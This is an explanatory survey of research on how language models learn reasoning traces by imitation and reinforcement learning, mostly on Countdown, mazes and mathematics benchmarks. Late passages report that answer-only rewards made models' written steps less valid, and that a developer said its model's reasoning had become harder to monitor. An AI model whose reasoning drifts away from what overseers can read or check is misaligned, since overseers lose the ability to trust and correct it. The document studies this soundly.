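A model can learn these behaviors through reward or through fine-tuning on traces that already contain them. DeepSeek used both methods to build R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the researchers fine-tuned the base model on thousands of example traces, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model again on selected outputs mixed with other text, and then ran a second stage of reinforcement learning.

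Supervised fine-tuning lowers the average loss over the *T* tokens of an example trace:

loss = −(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(token *t* | the problem and the tokens before *t*)

With natural logarithms, a token the model gave probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one it gave 0.5 adds 0.69. The formula ignores how a token affects the reasoning. If the teacher writes "let me double-check" and then repeats its result without recalculating, the student learns to do the same. RLVR trains on the model's own outputs and should reduce wording that causes calculation errors.

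Imitation can teach a model to carry out the steps it writes, and reward can leave empty verbal habits in place. To predict the 8 in "44 − 36 = 8", a model has to subtract, and to predict where "goal reached" appears, it has to compare a result with the target. Copying such text accurately means learning to do what the text describes. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) neither encourages nor discourages a useless phrase that is equally common in correct and incorrect outputs, so the phrase will probably survive unless it lowers the reward, for instance by making outputs run into the length limit.

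### Learning from written-out search

*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested imitation on Countdown before o1 and R1 appeared. The researchers trained a 250-million-parameter model from scratch on 500,000 puzzles with four numbers each. Simple search programs generated the training text, using twelve strategies that explored the possible moves in different orders. The programs reached the target in only 57 percent of the puzzles, and the researchers kept the failed searches in the training data. They trained a second model on the same puzzles with only the correct steps.

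In one of their examples, the task is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. The version with only correct steps is 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, 98 − 80 = 18. The text doesn't explain the first step, whose result is further from 18 than any of the starting numbers, so a model trained on such solutions has to guess how to begin. The search trace lists five possible first moves and five continuations of each before reaching 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12, 30 − 12 = 18.

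The model trained on search traces solved 51.3 percent of new puzzles, and the model trained on correct steps solved 25.7 percent. The comparison is a little uneven, because a trace that visits dozens of states has many chances to contain a solution. The researchers withheld a tenth of the targets from training, and the search model still solved 49.0 percent of puzzles with those targets. This suggests that it used the target in the prompt and had not merely memorized solutions for familiar ones.

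The researchers then improved the search model with two methods, STaR and APA. STaR fine-tunes a model on its own correct outputs. APA is a reinforcement learning method related to PPO, and the reward they used with it depended on both correctness and the length of the trace.

| Model | Accuracy, familiar targets | Accuracy, withheld targets | States visited per correct trace | Arithmetic errors per trace |
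|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search traces only | 51.3% | 49.0% | 75.0 | 2.25 |
| With STaR | 55.6% | 53.3% | 66.2 | 1.93 |
| With APA | 56.5% | 54.2% | 64.7 | 0.67 |

On puzzles with familiar targets (the last two columns), STaR and APA reached similar accuracy, but APA removed 70 percent of the arithmetic errors and STaR only 14 percent. STaR trains the model to copy successful traces whole, including mistakes in failed branches. APA trains a second network to predict the reward, so it can treat tokens in the same trace differently, which may be why it removed more errors.

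Compared with their examples, both improved models also visited more of the states prioritized by a strategy that aims for factors of the target. They solved about 4 percent of 10,000 puzzles that none of the search programs had solved.

### Learning to recognize a wrong step

In *Step Back to Leap Forward* (AAAI 2026), Yang, Zhu and colleagues argue that models like Stream of Search imitate search only superficially. A program that backtracks discards the failed branch, whereas a language model's failed branch stays in its input and can lead to loops and mistakes. Under the classical definition of backtracking, writing out an earlier state and continuing from it still counts as returning to that state. Keeping failed branches is a real drawback, though, since Yang and colleagues report that Stream of Search outputs average 3,160 tokens.

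Their training text includes partial solutions that end in a mistake. For the target 62 with the numbers 2, 39, 45 and 10, one example contains 45 − 39 = 6, then 39 + 6 = 45, then a backtracking marker. The second step is a mistake because the first already used the 39. The researchers left the wrong step out of the loss, so the model learned to flag mistakes without learning to make them. When the model solves a new puzzle, a program samples several outputs, discards or rewinds those that contain the marker, and returns the one the model gives the highest probability per token.

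| Training text and way of answering | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions, one output | 28.6% | 34.0% |
| With marked mistakes, one output | 28.9% | 31.1% |
| With marked mistakes, 32 samples, flagged ones discarded | 70.7% | 67.0% |
| With marked mistakes, 32 samples, one rewind allowed | 73.5% | 68.8% |

In Countdown, the model's ability to write the marker gave almost no benefit until a program acted on it. Most of the roughly 40-point gain came from discarding flagged outputs, and rewinding added only two or three points. Although the method's name emphasizes backtracking, in this game it mostly taught self-verification. On 20-by-20 mazes, however, learning to flag wrong moves raised the accuracy of single outputs from 62.2 to 89.3 percent.

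Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter model for three rounds on correct solutions that it had found in this way. Its accuracy on single outputs rose to 79.6 percent, and its outputs averaged only 34 tokens, enough for the solution and little else. The model had learned to choose good moves without writing out a search. Training on correct solutions picked by an exhaustive search program had brought it to only 28.6 percent. The choices in the model's own solutions may have been easier to learn because the model assigned those solutions high probability.

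*Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) describes a compromise that keeps the search but shortens it. The method takes one of the model's failed searches, inserts the next correct step where the search went wrong, deletes what followed, and lets the model continue. Yang and colleagues report that it reached 68.1 percent on Countdown with 591 tokens per output.

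### Copying a teacher's branching

Programs can write search traces for puzzles, but for mathematics in general, developers usually take traces from a stronger model. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave the same roughly 500,000 problems to two teacher models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They kept only traces with correct answers and fine-tuned four base models on each set. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

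| Student | After R1's traces | After gpt-oss's traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

The models trained on R1's traces did worse even though they predicted their training text better. Their loss settled between 0.2 and 0.3, against about 0.6 for the models trained on gpt-oss's traces. R1's traces contain more routine tokens, such as the digits of simple sums, and these are easy to predict, which lowers the average loss. In both sets, the tokens hardest to predict were words at turning points in the reasoning. In R1's traces these were often words like "Perhaps" and "Another", which start a new approach, while in gpt-oss's they were words like "Thus" and "yields", which continue the current one.

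Li and colleagues had another model label every step. In R1's traces, 33.3 percent of steps proposed a new approach, compared with 22.5 percent in gpt-oss's. R1 followed one proposal with another 53 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for gpt-oss. Qwen3-8B inherited this habit from R1 and sometimes proposed ideas that its trace had already shown to be dead ends, which a working search should avoid.

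Two experiments suggest that much of the copied branching was useless to the students. Deleting a random tenth of the steps from each training trace hurt gpt-oss's students considerably more than R1's students, some of which improved on some benchmarks. The researchers also sorted R1's traces by the share of steps containing branching words. Training on the half with the lowest share raised Qwen3-8B's average from 57.4 to 59.6 percent, while training on the other half lowered it to 56.2 percent. Removing the longest fifth of the traces lowered the average to 54.5 percent, so length was not the problem.

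This is consistent with the priming experiments, in which examples of backtracking helped Llama. Those examples gave Llama a behavior it almost entirely lacked, and Li and colleagues' labels count verification and backtracking separately from proposals. Proposing ideas without working them out hurt their students. The filtered traces closed less than half of Qwen3-8B's gap, so branching explains only part of the difference between the teachers.

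### Opening words that set the behavior

A word like "Perhaps" often marks a choice that the trace does not explain. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) studied what models learn from such choices, which they call forks in the road. In one of their example problems, *n* is 10 and six more variables form two chains, where each variable is the previous one plus a given number. The first chain runs from *n* through *m* and *k* to *h*, the second from *n* through *l* and *j* to *x*, and the question asks for *x*. A solution that starts from *n* must continue to either *m* or *l*. Only *l* leads to *x*, but the example solutions continue with *l* without explaining why.

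If a model cannot predict which of two branches is right, its loss is lowest, at 0.69, when it gives each a probability of 0.5. With repeated training on the same examples, it can lower its training loss further by linking the choice to irrelevant features of each problem. If it then chooses a branch with 99 percent confidence and is right on 70 percent of new problems, its accuracy on one attempt rises from 50 to about 70 percent. But the share of problems it solves within eight attempts falls from over 99 to about 72 percent, because it makes the same choice on nearly every attempt at a given problem.

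Nguyen and colleagues saw this pattern in models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Accuracy on a single attempt rose throughout training, while accuracy over many attempts rose and then fell. The models became confident in wrong branches as well as right ones, and reordering the definitions could change which branch they chose. When the example solutions worked backward from *x*, with no branch to choose, the models were nearly perfect. They also kept solving almost every problem within 32 attempts when each forward solution began with a line of backward chaining that explained the choice of branch, such as "*x* depends on *j* and *l*, so I choose *l*".

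Reinforcement learning did not solve the problem. The researchers fine-tuned models for one pass over either the forward or the backward solutions and then applied GRPO. Accuracy over many attempts fell for the models fine-tuned on forward solutions but not for the others. Some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found in models trained by RLVR may therefore come from the examples those models saw before RLVR.

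Nguyen and colleagues argue that deciding whether to backtrack is a similar fork. DeepSeek's small distilled models learned from a mixture of DeepSeek-V3 traces, which mostly go straight to an answer, and R1 traces, which often backtrack. When the researchers chose the first word of the trace, "Okay" or "Alright" consistently led to long traces with checks and reversals, while "To" tended to produce short, direct ones. Depending on the opening, accuracy on mathematics benchmarks varied by up to 20 percent and trace length by a factor of up to 5.8.

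Two of their examples show the effect the opening word can have. Asked for 66 + 50 in base 7, a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model worked out the digits 6 and 4 and a carried 1, but then gave 116 as the answer. When its trace had to begin with "Okay", it converted the numbers to base 10, added 48 and 35 to get 83, and converted the result back to get 146. It then redid the sum directly in base 7 and again got 146, the correct answer.

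In the second example, a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was asked for the capital of Greece. It answered Athens when its trace began with "The". When the trace began with "Okay", the model named Athens early but kept bringing up Thessaloniki and finally gave that as its answer. In the base-7 sum, a second calculation could have exposed an error in the first. The trace about Greece contained no such independent check, so the repeated doubts only gave the model more chances to change a right answer.

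Without a chosen opening, the models tended to write long traces for simple facts and short ones for arithmetic in unusual bases, where forcing them to backtrack raised accuracy by up to 60 percent. They evidently did not deliberate more on harder problems. The effect of the opening is the clearest case of a verbal cue triggering search-like behavior, although the models could still find errors through that behavior.

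The explanation based on mixed sources is less certain, because Nguyen and colleagues studied these models without retraining them. Their closest controlled experiment was about a different choice, whether to solve school word problems in ordinary language or in code. Half of the training solutions used ordinary language and half used code. When each problem appeared with only one method, the models increasingly used one method per problem, and their accuracy over many attempts fell, but accuracy stayed stable when each problem appeared with both methods.

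### A change of rules

The best-known argument for reward over imitation is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game similar to Countdown, in which the model must make 24 from four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. In a second task, the model learned to navigate city streets with compass directions and then had to use words like "left" and "right".

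| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The card figures are shares of games won, and the navigation figures are shares of correct steps, all under the changed rules. If the fine-tuned models had learned a verbal habit, we would expect their scores to collapse in this way. A model that kept writing compass directions after the prompt had asked for "left" and "right" would get nearly every step wrong. When the rule never changes in the training examples, a model can learn to copy them without using the rule.

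The case for reinforcement learning is weaker than the title suggests. In the card games, the reinforced models still failed on at least 85 percent of the new puzzles. They also had help from a verifier, which responded to each attempt and let them try again. With a single round of verification, reinforcement learning improved performance on the text version of the card game by only 0.48 points under the changed rule, compared with 5.99 points with ten rounds. Much of what carried over may have been the ability to use a goal test supplied from outside.

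Chu and colleagues also found that the results of reinforcement learning depended on how much fine-tuning came before it. Reinforcement learning failed completely without any prior fine-tuning, because the base model wrote long, rambling responses from which the verifier could not extract a usable answer. It also could not restore the ability to follow a new rule in a model that had been fine-tuned too much.

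### Teachers, data and model size

Imitation seems best at teaching the form of a behavior, such as the layout of a search, the wording of a check, and how often a trace branches. It can also teach a working procedure when each line follows from the lines before it, as in Stream of Search. It is worst at teaching when to use a behavior, because the examples seldom give the reason. There is better evidence that behaviors learned by reward carry over to changed rules, but most of it comes from one model with outside feedback. Reward can also preserve choices that the model learned badly from examples.

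When distillation does well, the quality of the teacher is hard to separate from the method. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek's distilled models did better than the instruction-tuned versions of the same small models. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which tries to make fine-tuning generalize better by filtering its data, cites earlier work in which distillation gave relatively small models better reasoning than reinforcement learning did. But a distilled student learns from the results of reinforcement learning on a far larger model, while a small model trained by RLVR learns only from its own attempts. Any advantage for distillation may therefore just mean that the teacher was better at mathematics.

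The amount of data seems to matter less than its content, at least in Li and colleagues' experiments, where students trained on half of R1's traces did better than students trained on all of them. The effect of model size is less clear. The choice of teacher changed Llama-3.1-8B's score by 21 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by about 5, but it also changed the score of Qwen2.5-7B, which is smaller than the Llama model, by only about 5. What the base models had learned in pretraining probably mattered more than their size, as it did when Qwen and Llama started reinforcement learning with different habits.

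## Whether the meaning of the written steps matters

A student model can copy the form of a teacher's reasoning without learning when each step is useful, so perhaps training only needs to supply the form. Researchers have tested this by training models on traces with random digits, shuffled steps, or steps written for a different problem. Some of these models did about as well as models trained on sound traces. Kambhampati's laboratory ran several of the experiments, and he takes them as evidence that traces can help a model without meaning what they appear to mean.

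### The argument against reading traces as thought

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, accept that models answer more accurately when they write something first, but deny that the meaning people find in the text explains why. Because RLVR usually rewards only the answer, training doesn't push the steps to be valid. Models also learn from text that people wrote, so their traces would resemble human reasoning even if the words played no part in reaching the answer. In their experiments, right answers sometimes follow invalid steps, and training on nonsensical traces can raise accuracy as much as training on valid ones. In another of their studies, people who saw a trace trusted the answer more, whether or not it was right. They conclude that people should check the solution itself and that developers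 should not try to make traces look human.

Their claim is narrower than the title suggests, because they say only that traces need not have a meaning people can read, not that they never do. They suggest that a trace works as an addition to the prompt. For a task *T*, there may be some text *A* such that

P(the model solves *T* when given *T* and *A*) > P(the model solves *T* when given *T* alone)

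and training teaches the model to write such text for itself. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati compared this to mumbling to jog one's memory, where it barely matters what the words are.

However, the inequality is compatible with search, because a correct partial result, such as the 560 in the Countdown trace, is also an addition of this kind. The proposal is an alternative to search only if the content of the addition doesn't matter.

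Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that "aha" can't mark an insight, because writing it only adds one token to the input for the model's next prediction. But the same is true of every token a model writes, including the digits of a correct calculation. The experiments with "Wait," and opening words such as "Okay" show how much one added word can change what follows.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees with the critics. He told Quanta Magazine that a model that had solved an open mathematical problem was "reasoning like a human would" and that anyone could look at its chain of thought. But according to Quanta, OpenAI had released only a rewritten summary. His better argument is that some earlier negative results came from a quirk of models that are now obsolete. All the researchers Quanta interviewed accepted that findings on small, open models may not carry over to the latest commercial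 ones.

The blogger Sean Goedecke raised a related objection to a different study of a toy model. He thinks that reasoning involves choosing between options and recognizing a wrong turn, and that this takes something as flexible as human language. The objection is weaker against Kambhampati's maze experiments, where the written search does choose between options, but mathematics may still need language in a way that mazes don't.

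### Three claims about traces

People in this debate often conflate three claims: that traces need not be correct, need not be readable, and need not carry information about the problem. Each can be true without the others. The Countdown trace that gave 40 − 14 − 20 as −10 was incorrect, but it still moved the model past a dead end. A trace can be correct even if it is in a language the reader doesn't know. A row of dots carries no information about the problem, but it gives the model extra computation.

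The claim about information matters most to the question of search. Written steps can still be a search if they contain an arithmetic error or switch languages, but not if they have nothing to do with the problem.

### Whether the steps have to be correct

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, and then repeated the training with altered traces. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

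| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 56.7% |
| Unaltered, with correct answers | 66.3% |
| Traces that end in wrong answers | 63.1% |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70 percent of digits replaced | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced | 2.7% |
| All reflective keywords, such as "wait", removed | 63.0% |

Removing a fifth of the keywords gave 62.3 percent, while removing half gave 65.9 percent, so differences of three or four points may be chance. Still, the model clearly kept most of its improvement when its examples contained many errors. Priming Llama on wrong Countdown solutions gave a similar result.

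The digit experiment does not show that a model can reason with wrong numbers. When a program replaces 70 percent of digits with random ones, one replacement in ten restores the original, so the right digit still appears 37 percent of the time and each wrong digit only 7 percent. A model that writes the most likely digit will therefore usually write the right one. When the program replaces every digit, all ten are equally likely and the model learns to write random digits. The collapse to 2.7 percent is hard to interpret, because the model presumably writes random digits in its answers too.

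In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) could check the steps a model wrote itself. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, using logs of A* search as the training traces. Each log entry adds a square to the list of candidates or marks it as explored, and gives its coordinates, the cost so far and the estimated cost to the goal. A program can replay a log the model writes and reject it if, for example, the search enters a wall, explores a square that was never a candidate, or leads to a different path from the one the model submits.

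One model was trained on 500,000 mazes without loops, and another on 500,000 mazes with randomly placed walls, which can contain loops. The first solved 79.9 percent of new mazes of the same kind, and 97.7 percent of its correct paths came after a valid log. For the second, the figures were 56.2 and 81.1 percent. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that if valid steps and right answers were reliably connected, 100 percent of correct paths would come with valid logs. That standard is severe, because a log can run to thousands of tokens and one bad entry invalidates all of it, even though an error on a dead-end branch may not affect the path.

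The connection weakened on mazes that needed longer searches. In a further experiment, a model trained on logs of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 16.2 percent of mazes needing 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and only about half of its correct paths followed a valid log. The models also sometimes wrote a log that obeyed the rules and then gave a path that didn't match it. The loop-free model did this in 8.2 percent of its outputs across all the kinds of maze tested.

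Valmeekam and colleagues also tested whether the models write longer logs for harder mazes. On mazes like those in its training, the length of the loop-free model's log had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the length of the true A* log. On random-wall mazes, the correlation was 0.02, but the model solved none of these, so the lengths come from failed attempts. On 100 grids with the start and goal in open space, it solved five and often wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. Within its training range, the model wrote longer logs for harder mazes, as a search should, but it had not learned A* as a general procedure.

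Reinforcement learning with GRPO, which rewarded only the path, improved accuracy but had mixed effects on the logs. The loop-free model's accuracy on its own kind of maze rose to 89.6 percent, and a slightly larger share of its correct paths had a valid log. The random-wall model's accuracy rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of its correct paths with a valid log fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. This is the clearest evidence from small models that rewarding answers can make steps less correct.

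Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, studied the same question with pretrained models and ordinary text. In one example, a passage lists the employers of Morus Hasratyan, and the model is asked where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, which employed him from 1964 to 1975. A sound trace first classifies how the two jobs relate in time, then quotes the relevant line. For a second training set, the researchers deliberately chose the wrong relation and the wrong line but kept the right answer.

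Training on wrong traces did not consistently lower accuracy. After such training, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model quoted a line about the Royal Air Force College Cranwell in 1959 and then correctly answered with the museum. Models trained on correct traces also reached correct answers after making mistakes in the steps. Only 28 percent of test problems had both a correct trace and a correct answer, although that figure would be low for any model that seldom wrote a correct trace.

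Models can often solve this task without a written trace. Fine-tuning on questions and answers alone raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 6.4 to 60.3 percent. A model that can find the right line without writing anything down can still answer correctly after writing down the wrong one.

These experiments strongly support the claim that training examples need not be correct. They give weaker support to the claim that the steps a model writes for itself need not be correct, because most correct maze paths came after valid logs, except when the searches were long or the model had been trained with GRPO.

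### Whether the steps have to be readable

Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether the traces that help a model most are the ones readers find clearest. They fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter models on DeepSeek-R1's traces, on summaries and explanations of those traces, and on the short two-step traces from their first experiment. R1's traces gave the best accuracy. The researchers then showed each kind of trace to a separate group of 25 people. Readers rated R1's traces worst, with an average of 3.39 out of 5 for interpretability and 4.59 out of 5 for the mental effort they required. These scores suggest that readers found the traces tiring and not very clear, but could still partly follow them.

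Reinforcement learning can push the wording further from what readers expect. The best-known case is R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese. A model gets its readable style from pretraining, and a reward for correct answers does nothing to preserve it. Kambhampati and colleagues expect readability to decline further as developers rely more on such rewards. They also cite a drop in accuracy when DeepSeek fine-tuned on carefully written English traces as evidence that making traces readable lowers accuracy. But DeepSeek changed several other things between R1-Zero and R1, so comparing the two models can't isolate the effect of wording.

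Mixing languages is weak evidence about whether the meaning of the steps matters, since a bilingual reader could follow them. Similarly, the A* logs look like rows of coordinates to most people, but a program can check every entry. If the text drifted until neither a person nor a program could interpret it, it would be harder to assess, because nobody could tell hidden meaning from noise.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. Outsiders can't examine the wording because OpenAI hides the full traces. The available evidence supports the claim that a trace can help a model even when people find it hard to read, but that evidence comes from open models and doesn't show how far the wording can drift before accuracy suffers.

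### Whether the steps have to carry information about the problem

Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by shuffling the A* logs among the training mazes, so that each example contained a maze, the log of a search through a different maze, and the correct path through the first maze. Training therefore did not teach the model to match its log to the maze, and none of the logs it wrote for new mazes was valid. All figures in the table are percentages of mazes solved.

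| Test mazes | Loop-free training, paths only | Loop-free training, correct logs | Loop-free training, swapped logs | Random-wall training, correct logs | Random-wall training, swapped logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free, same generator as the loop-free training set | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 | 40.8 | 45.8 |
| Loop-free, Kruskal's algorithm | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 44.6 | 51.0 |
| Loop-free, depth-first generator | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 | 19.9 | 29.0 |
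| Cave-like, with loops | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 62.1 | 95.4 |
| Random walls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 56.2 | 89.1 |

Models with swapped logs did as well as those with correct logs on most loop-free mazes and much better on mazes with loops. Retraining the random-wall models with a different random seed narrowed the gap on random-wall mazes, but the model with swapped logs still solved more of them, 86.8 percent against 64.9 percent. After GRPO, the loop-free model with swapped logs solved 99.5 percent of loop-free mazes, although all its logs were still invalid.

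With 50,000 training mazes, accuracy dropped when some of the logs came from other mazes and recovered when all of them did. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than correctness. A model trained only on irrelevant logs can learn to ignore them when it writes the path, but a model trained on a mix of relevant and irrelevant logs can't tell which ones to use.

The experiment doesn't show why irrelevant logs help. Writing them may give the model time to work out the path in its internal activations. Or the model may have learned from the logs during training how mazes work, such as which squares are next to each other, and this knowledge would still be useful if it wrote no log. Making the trained model answer without a log would help distinguish these explanations.

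Older research supports the first explanation. In 2024, according to Quanta Magazine, researchers at New York University showed that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. The dots can't store a partial result in words, so the model must do any useful work internally. William Merrill, one of the researchers, told Quanta that a chain of thought isn't guaranteed to be meaningful. But placeholder tokens had almost no effect on Llama when Gandhi and colleagues used them for priming.

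Li and colleagues got a very different result when they disrupted the order of steps in mathematical traces. They altered only the reasoning and left the written solution at the end of each example unchanged.

| Share of steps altered | Steps shuffled | Steps deleted | Steps replaced with steps from other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 62.3% | 62.3% | 63.7% |
| 67% | 57.2% | 53.5% | 52.0% |
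| 100% | 56.1% | 49.5% | 44.5% |

The model scored 56.7 percent before any training and 66.3 percent after training on intact traces. Shuffling all the steps removed the whole benefit, and replacing them all left the model well below its untrained score. The replacement steps all came from traces with correct answers, and the outputs remained long, so neither wrong content nor short outputs explain the drop.

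The altered models picked up the wording of a search without searching, and reflective keywords were neither necessary nor sufficient for better accuracy. The model trained on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted used 45 times as many of these keywords as before training and wrote nine times as much, but its accuracy did not improve. After training on fully shuffled traces, the model began more than 92 percent of its responses with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", although it had nothing yet to reconsider. Models trained on traces with replaced steps wrote "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

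The preprint's title is misleading in adding that structure matters and content does not, and the published version, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, drops that phrase. A step that tries a different approach makes sense only if an earlier step tried another one, so putting the steps out of order destroys much of their content. The experiments with wrong digits preserved the relation of each step to the ones before it.

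Kambhampati and colleagues cite this study in support of their position but describe only its results on faulty content. Its results on order are evidence against their position. The study may conflict with the maze experiments partly because the steps were disrupted in different ways. A swapped log is a coherent search of the wrong maze, while Li and colleagues' replaced steps came from many different problems and did not fit together. Another difference is that the maze models had never read any text, whereas Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already solved more than half of the mathematics problems and could be misled by what it wrote.

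An experiment in the appendix to *Beyond Semantics* helps separate these explanations because it used coherent swapped traces with a pretrained model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 loop-free mazes, this time with the logs written in English.

| Test mazes | Paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free, same generator as in training | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
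| Loop-free, depth-first generator | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Cave-like, with loops | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
| Random walls | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

The researchers consider these results largely consistent with their others, because the model trained on swapped traces did far better than the untrained one, which solved 1.3 percent of the first kind. But training on paths alone worked at least as well almost everywhere, so the swapped traces added nothing. Correct traces added 21 points on the depth-first mazes, where every correct path followed a valid trace. They didn't help on the cave-like mazes, where the model trained on paths alone did best. The researchers suspect that Qwen3-8B's pretraining data already included maze problems and that the model needed to learn only the answer format.

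The claim that a trace need not carry information about the problem is therefore well supported for small models trained from scratch on one task. The two experiments with irrelevant steps in larger pretrained models are evidence against it, and those models are more like the reasoning models people use.

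## Reasoning traces analyzed as search trees

Training on shuffled steps hurt Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which suggests that how steps build on one another matters. This structure is hard to see in a model's own trace, which can run to thousands of words. Several groups of researchers therefore redraw traces as trees, with a branch for each line of reasoning the model pursued. They can then measure how widely and how far ahead the model explored, and test whether the exploration affected its answer.

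### Drawing the tree

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReJump*, represent a reasoning trace as a tree in which each node is a partial solution and the root is the point before the model has worked anything out. The Countdown trace that makes 28 from 20, 14 and 40 becomes a tree of nine nodes, two levels deep. Three branches leave the root, for 40 − 14, 40 + 14 and 40 × 14. The difference and the sum each lead to two leaves, one that subtracts 20 and one that adds it, and the product leads to a single leaf that divides by 20.

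The tree does not show the order of events, so Zeng's group also records the model's jumps from node to node. Each jump is a calculation, a verification (returning to a node to check it) or a backtrack (returning to a node to continue differently). The group derives six measures from the tree and the jumps.

| Measure | Definition | Value for the Countdown trace |
|---|---|---|
| Solution count | Number of leaves | 5 |
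| Jump distance | Average number of edges between one attempted solution and the next | 3 |
| Success rate | Share of attempts that are correct | 20% |
| Overthinking rate | Share of attempts made after the first correct one | 0% |
| Verification rate | Share of jumps that are verifications | 0%, if "not 28" counts as part of the attempt |
| Forgetting | Whether the trace works out the same leaf twice | No |

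Going from 40 − 14 − 20 to 40 − 14 + 20 crosses two edges, because the two attempts share the step 40 − 14. Going from there to 40 + 14 − 20 crosses four, because the path goes up to the root and back down. The distances between successive attempts are 2, 4, 2 and 4, which average 3.

*What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a tool called LCoT2Tree to draw a different kind of tree. The language model DeepSeek-V3 first condenses the trace into a sketch of the solution's main steps. The tool then cuts the trace into pieces at cues such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and DeepSeek-V3 matches each piece to a step in the sketch. A piece that moves on to a later step becomes a child of the piece before it. Any other piece starts a new branch from the level above its own step. Depth here means progress through the solution, whereas in a game tree it means how many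 moves ahead the player looked. A verbal habit can also shape the tree, because a "Wait" followed by a restatement of the same step counts as a new branch.

Two other schemes are designed for specific kinds of problems. *Playing Psychic* (Fang, He et al., 2026) links each segment of a trace on a programming problem to an earlier segment as a continuation, a contrast or a rephrasing. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma et al., 2026) uses life-and-death problems from the board game Go, in which one side must find the move that saves or captures a group of stones. Its nodes are moves and verdicts on lines of play, each with a time stamp.

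In every case a language model does the labeling, so its mistakes become features of the tree. Tree similarity measures such mistakes by counting the insertions and deletions needed to turn one tree into another:

similarity = 1 − (number of insertions and deletions) / (number of nodes in the larger tree)

A labeler that missed one leaf of the nine-node Countdown tree would score 0.89. The four-in-a-row study in the table is by Chen and colleagues, a different group from the one that trained models on random rewards.

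| Study | Main labeler | Evidence that the trees are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | The trees help predict correct answers |
| Zeng and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Similarity of 0.94 to known trees in an arithmetic game; people judged about 80% of trees for mathematics problems correct |
| Fang and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-235B | The trees help predict correct answers |
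| Bai and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93–98% agreement with two experts on 300 problems |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5 | Similarity of 0.956 to a person's trees for 140 traces |

The 0.94 for the arithmetic game probably overstates how well the labeler works. Zeng's group started from 82 known trees and had Gemini write matching traces, which people then corrected, so Gemini was labeling text it had written itself. Chen's group used natural traces and also reported stricter measures. GPT-5 reproduced the human annotator's tree exactly in 75 percent of cases, and the typical mismatch was a single node. A simple program that collected every board coordinate in the text overcounted the moves. It found 18.1 coordinates per trace where the annotator marked 6.3 moves, because models also name squares when they describe the board.

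### Structure as a predictor of right answers

Jiang's group collected answers from five reasoning models to questions in mathematics, science, code and general knowledge. Half of the answers were right, so guessing would be 50 percent accurate. A classifier given only the length of each response predicted whether the answer was right with an average accuracy of 67 to 72 percent, depending on the model. A small neural network given the tree of its reasoning averaged 71 to 77 percent. The gain was largest on general knowledge and almost zero for DeepSeek-R1 on code. A modest gain is not surprising, because the tree contains much more information than the length alone.

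Wrong answers tended to come from trees that had too many branches at one point, ran straight to the end, or skipped steps. Jiang and colleagues also found well-formed trees that ended in wrong answers, usually because the model had misread the question or miscalculated. Some right answers came from guessing or brute-force enumeration.

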